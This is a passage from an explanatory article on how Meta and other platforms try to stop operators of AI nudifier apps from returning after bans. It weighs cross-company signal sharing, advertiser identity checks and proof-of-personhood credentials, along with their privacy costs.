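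The disguised apps, which WIRED linked to the Hong Kong company KeLing Technology Limited, are a worse sign. According to Bot Mutiny, Meta said it had banned KeLing from advertising in 2025, after KeLing ignored a cease-and-desist letter. The apps began appearing near the end of that year and multiplied in the spring of 2026, with advertisements run under false payer names. So the ban did not keep the operator out, because Meta could not recognise it when it came back. After WIRED got in touch, the public traces connecting KeLing to the apps disappeared.

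Operators seem able to replace a company registered in Hong Kong almost as easily as a Facebook page. A director who faces arrest is harder to replace, so the French arrest after the seizure of CFAKE.com may matter more than the loss of the domain. But arrests require police in the right country who are willing to act.

Some intermediaries have more to lose than the operators. The Tech Transparency Project traced thousands of nudifier ads to GatherOne, an agency that is one of Meta's main partners in China and says it produces more than 30,000 ads a month. Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) reports that GatherOne stopped opening new ad accounts for nudifying and face-swap services after questions from Bloomberg News. An agency with clients in gaming and finance cannot close and come back, so the threat of losing Meta's business should matter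 to it.

Two things limit this approach. First, only about 40 of the 11,336 advertisements in Indicator's count seemed connected to GatherOne, though Indicator matched them by name and would have missed accounts under other names. Second, Meta earns money from the same agencies. Katie Paul, who runs the Tech Transparency Project, told Indicator that Meta could stop such advertisements before they appear but would lose revenue. That is her accusation, and Meta says it takes aggressive steps against nudifiers. Still, platforms have an incentive not to check every agency strictly, because doing so may lose them many advertisers.

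### Sharing signals between companies

An operator whom Meta bans can keep using Google, Apple and TikTok until each company discovers the operator itself. Companies can shorten that delay by telling one another. Since March 2025, Meta has shared the addresses of nudifier apps and websites through Lantern, a programme that technology companies set up to share information about child abuse. By June it had shared more than 3,800 addresses, or roughly 350 a week.

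Meta has not said what the other companies did with the web addresses it shared. In theory, sharing an address should shorten an operator's survival on every platform at once. It should also reduce their earnings, since a domain that works on only one platform brings in fewer customers. But an address is the cheapest thing for an operator to replace, and one security company counted almost 500 domains linked to the disguised network. Companies also may not act on the reports they receive. Meta let through thousands of advertisements for domains and publishers that Indicator had reported to it directly.

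Signals that are harder for operators to change would stay useful for longer. AI Forensics linked 444 apps through their websites' settings, without access to private data. Apple, Google and the payment companies could look for shared bank accounts, developer details or devices, which outsiders cannot see.

More durable signals reveal more about a person. Sharing the address of a nudifier harms nobody's privacy. But when a company shares a phone number or a device identifier, several others learn that a particular person has been accused of something, and one company's mistake can close that person's accounts everywhere. Suppose five companies each wrongly ban one user in 10,000. If they act independently, almost nobody loses all five accounts, but if they all act on the same list, everyone wrongly on it does. A sharing programme therefore needs a way for people to learn that they are on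 the list and to object. This is fairly ordinary for advertisers and app developers, who are businesses with contracts, but it is harder to offer private users, because telling a real offender how the company recognised him helps him avoid detection next time.

### Identity checks and proof of personhood

Identity checks make it harder to replace a banned account. Niverthi and colleagues point out that ban evasion is easier to detect on a site such as eBay, which holds people's bank details, than on most social networks. A person has a limited number of passports and bank accounts and cannot lawfully use AI to create more.

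Advertisers are the obvious first group to verify, because they have little claim to anonymity. Current checks are weak. Greece Fact Check (2026) found that third-party promotion companies sometimes paid for nudifier apps' advertisements on Meta. In many cases Meta's public ad library displayed a trade name or a pseudonym, so a reader could not tell who benefited. Requiring the real beneficiary's verified name would not burden ordinary users and would make each return more expensive, although an operator could still pay someone to lend their name.

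Checking the identity of everyone who posts could put some people at risk. Wikipedia does not ask for personal details because exposure could threaten some contributors' careers or safety. Exposure could also harm a woman who describes an abusive partner under a false name, or a deepfake victim who asks for advice on a forum and does not want her colleagues to find her post.

From 2007, South Korea required its larger websites to verify the identity of everyone who posted. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of a Korean portal and its social network. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding that it had not clearly reduced illegal posts, had sent users to foreign sites, and restricted free speech. The Korean case shows that identity checks can do real harm, but it doesn't settle whether platforms should require them, because it is one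 country's experience from before generative AI and the rule was aimed at rude people rather than at one man with 200 accounts.

Proof of personhood is meant to let a site recognize returning banned users without learning who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that someone is a real person and gives them a cryptographic credential. When they join a site, the credential produces a code that is always the same for that person on that site and different on every other site. The site can therefore detect a banned person trying to return, but two sites cannot compare codes to find out that they share a user.

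Such a credential would limit an operator to as many accounts as he can recruit people. A site still could not be sure who is typing, since someone could lend a credential to an operator and let software run the account. If people would lend theirs for 10 dollars and an account earns 12 before the platform bans it, the operator makes 2 dollars on each. If the platform halves the time an account survives, he loses 4 dollars on each. He would also have to find 50 new people every day, since he could not use the same person twice on the same site.

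A credential that makes bans hard to evade also makes it hard for people banned by mistake to return. At present, someone who is wrongly banned and whose appeal nobody reads can open another account. A strict credential system would shut that person out permanently, along with anyone the issuer refuses or cannot reach, such as refugees without documents. A platform could limit this harm by letting people read and post without the credential and requiring it only where re-entry does most damage, for example before someone can buy advertisements, publish an app or sell a service. This would do little to stop a man who wants to post one picture of a colleague, because he needs only one account and can probably get it.
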